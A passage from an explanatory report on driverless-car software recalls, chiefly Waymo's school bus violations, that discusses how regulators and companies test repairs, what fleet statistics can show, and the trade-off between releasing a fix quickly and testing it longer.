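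The November fix addressed a car wrongly deciding that it is in the way. According to the NTSB, this car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. Both failures broke the same rule, but even a perfect repair of the first fault might not have prevented the second failure.

Some failures may also have come before the faulty release. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and that software cannot have caused any that happened before 20 August.

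NHTSA states in its recall query that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA opened the query to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query was still open at the start of December 2026, so NHTSA had not concluded that the fix failed.

Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, their rate could have fallen. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 24 in the nine months of school after it. The monthly rate would have fallen by 73%. NHTSA's text does not give the number of incidents or how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

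Waymo's own claims have the same gap. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company maintained the November update had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour. In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

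### Testing a repair against the whole rule

Testing a known cause of a failure checks only that cause. To show that a repair works for every stopped school bus, engineers have to start from the rule that the car must stay stopped as long as the bus's signals are active, then list the conditions under which a car might break the rule.

The known incidents supply several conditions to test. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that came from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side. In Austin, a Waymo car faced a stopped school bus on a wide road while other drivers went past. The list of conditions might include three directions of approach, seven models of bus, four kinds of light, traffic that stops or keeps moving, and a remote assistant who answers correctly, wrongly or late, which together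 make 504 combinations. A simulator can run them all many times, but a four-hour test with real buses can cover only a few, such as those that depend on how flashing lights look to the cameras.

If the tests treat the remote assistant's answer as a disturbance, a good repair should help the car tolerate some wrong answers, whereas better training for assistants would only make them less common. For example, the car could stay stopped while its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm, or it could ask a second person.

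Testers should also withhold some combinations from the engineers, and the regression suite should include the old incidents. After the release, the fleet provides a large test. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, put its school bus encounters at thousands a week. If the fleet has 3,000 encounters a week, one week without a violation supports an upper limit of about one violation per 1,000 encounters, by the 3/n rule from the section on held-out tests. A fleet at that limit would still commit three violations a week. Evidence that the fleet commits fewer than one a month would take about 13 weeks without a violation. The company would also need to detect its own violations reliably and publish the number of encounters so that others could check the result.

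### Repairs that seem to have worked

Cars from Zoox, another driverless taxi company, sometimes braked too hard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links this behaviour to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox had sent new software to all affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, and it filed a recall in March 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation later that month, citing its own analysis and Zoox's data, which indicated that the update had resolved the hard braking.

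This is better evidence than a company's announcement because the regulator examined the data, but it is still limited. The investigation covered only 258 vehicles, some of the data came from the company under investigation, and NHTSA's summary does not include braking rates from before and after the repair. A car that brakes less readily may also stop too late for a real hazard, and the summary reports no test for that.

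Waymo's repair of another fault was less complete. The company listed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). New software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but Waymo claimed only that this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 after two recalls and its own analysis of the data, as The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported. In the same month, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm, then rolled forward and touched it at 2 mph, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. One contact is too little evidence to estimate how often such failures still occurred, but it shows that they had not ended.

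### Who approves a change and who chooses the tests

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release or choose the test cases, but it can investigate failures, demand information and press for a recall. In all three of these software recalls, the company finished the repair before it filed, by three weeks for the school bus fix and by more than four months for the other two. Such a recall puts the repair on record and opens it to later scrutiny, but no outsider has to test the new version first.

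Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, including EU members, require approval before a vehicle is sold. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver. An independent technical service selects the exact parameters of the approval tests, so a manufacturer may know that another car will cut in during a test, but not at what speed or distance. If the manufacturer later changes the approved type, it must notify the approval authority, which decides whether the existing approval remains valid.

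UN Regulation No. 156, from the same year, covers software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management process and must assess whether each update affects an approved system. In 2022 the EU adopted separate rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which combine tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. Under such rules, a manufacturer would probably have to involve an authority before releasing a change to the way a car predicts other road users. That gives outsiders a chance to find a regression, but it can also delay an urgent repair.

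The aviation industry standards body RTCA guided the development of ACAS Xa, according to Aerospace America. One manufacturer cannot simply revise its own version, because the aircraft in an encounter have to coordinate their instructions.

### How fast to change a design

The school bus fault is evidence both for and against frequent redesign. A routine update caused it by changing one part of the software in a way that made an older part malfunction. More testing before that release might have caught it. But Waymo was also able to respond before the end of the school term because it could update thousands of cars in 12 days.

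The better choice depends on how much harm the existing fault does while engineers test the repair. Suppose a fault causes three violations a week, and an immediate fix has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that causes violations just as often and takes eight weeks to remove. Releasing the fix at once would cause 0.1 × 3 × 8 = 2.4 further violations on average. If four more weeks of testing would certainly catch the new fault, the existing fault would cause 12 violations during the delay, so the quick release is better. If each violation from the new fault could do ten times as much harm, the quick release would cause the equivalent of 24 violations on average, and waiting would be better.

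By this reasoning, it makes sense to collect many changes to ACAS X into one thoroughly tested revision. Airliners already had TCAS, which worked well despite its needless alerts, so a delay did little harm, whereas a mistake in the new table could have contributed to a collision between two full aircraft. Repeating simulations, flight tests and approval for every small improvement would also be expensive.

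Waiting is harder to defend when a taxi fleet has a fault that recurs every week, but the company can also restrict where and when its cars drive while it tests the repair. Waymo has done this for other faults. After one of its cars met a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. In acknowledging another recall, for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, NHTSA noted that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software.

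Such restrictions reduce the company's revenue and inconvenience some passengers, but they prevent most failures of the known kind without new driving software. The Austin school district asked for a similar restriction, only during the hours when children board and leave their buses. If Waymo had agreed, it could have tested its repair on a wider range of school bus encounters before relying on it near children.
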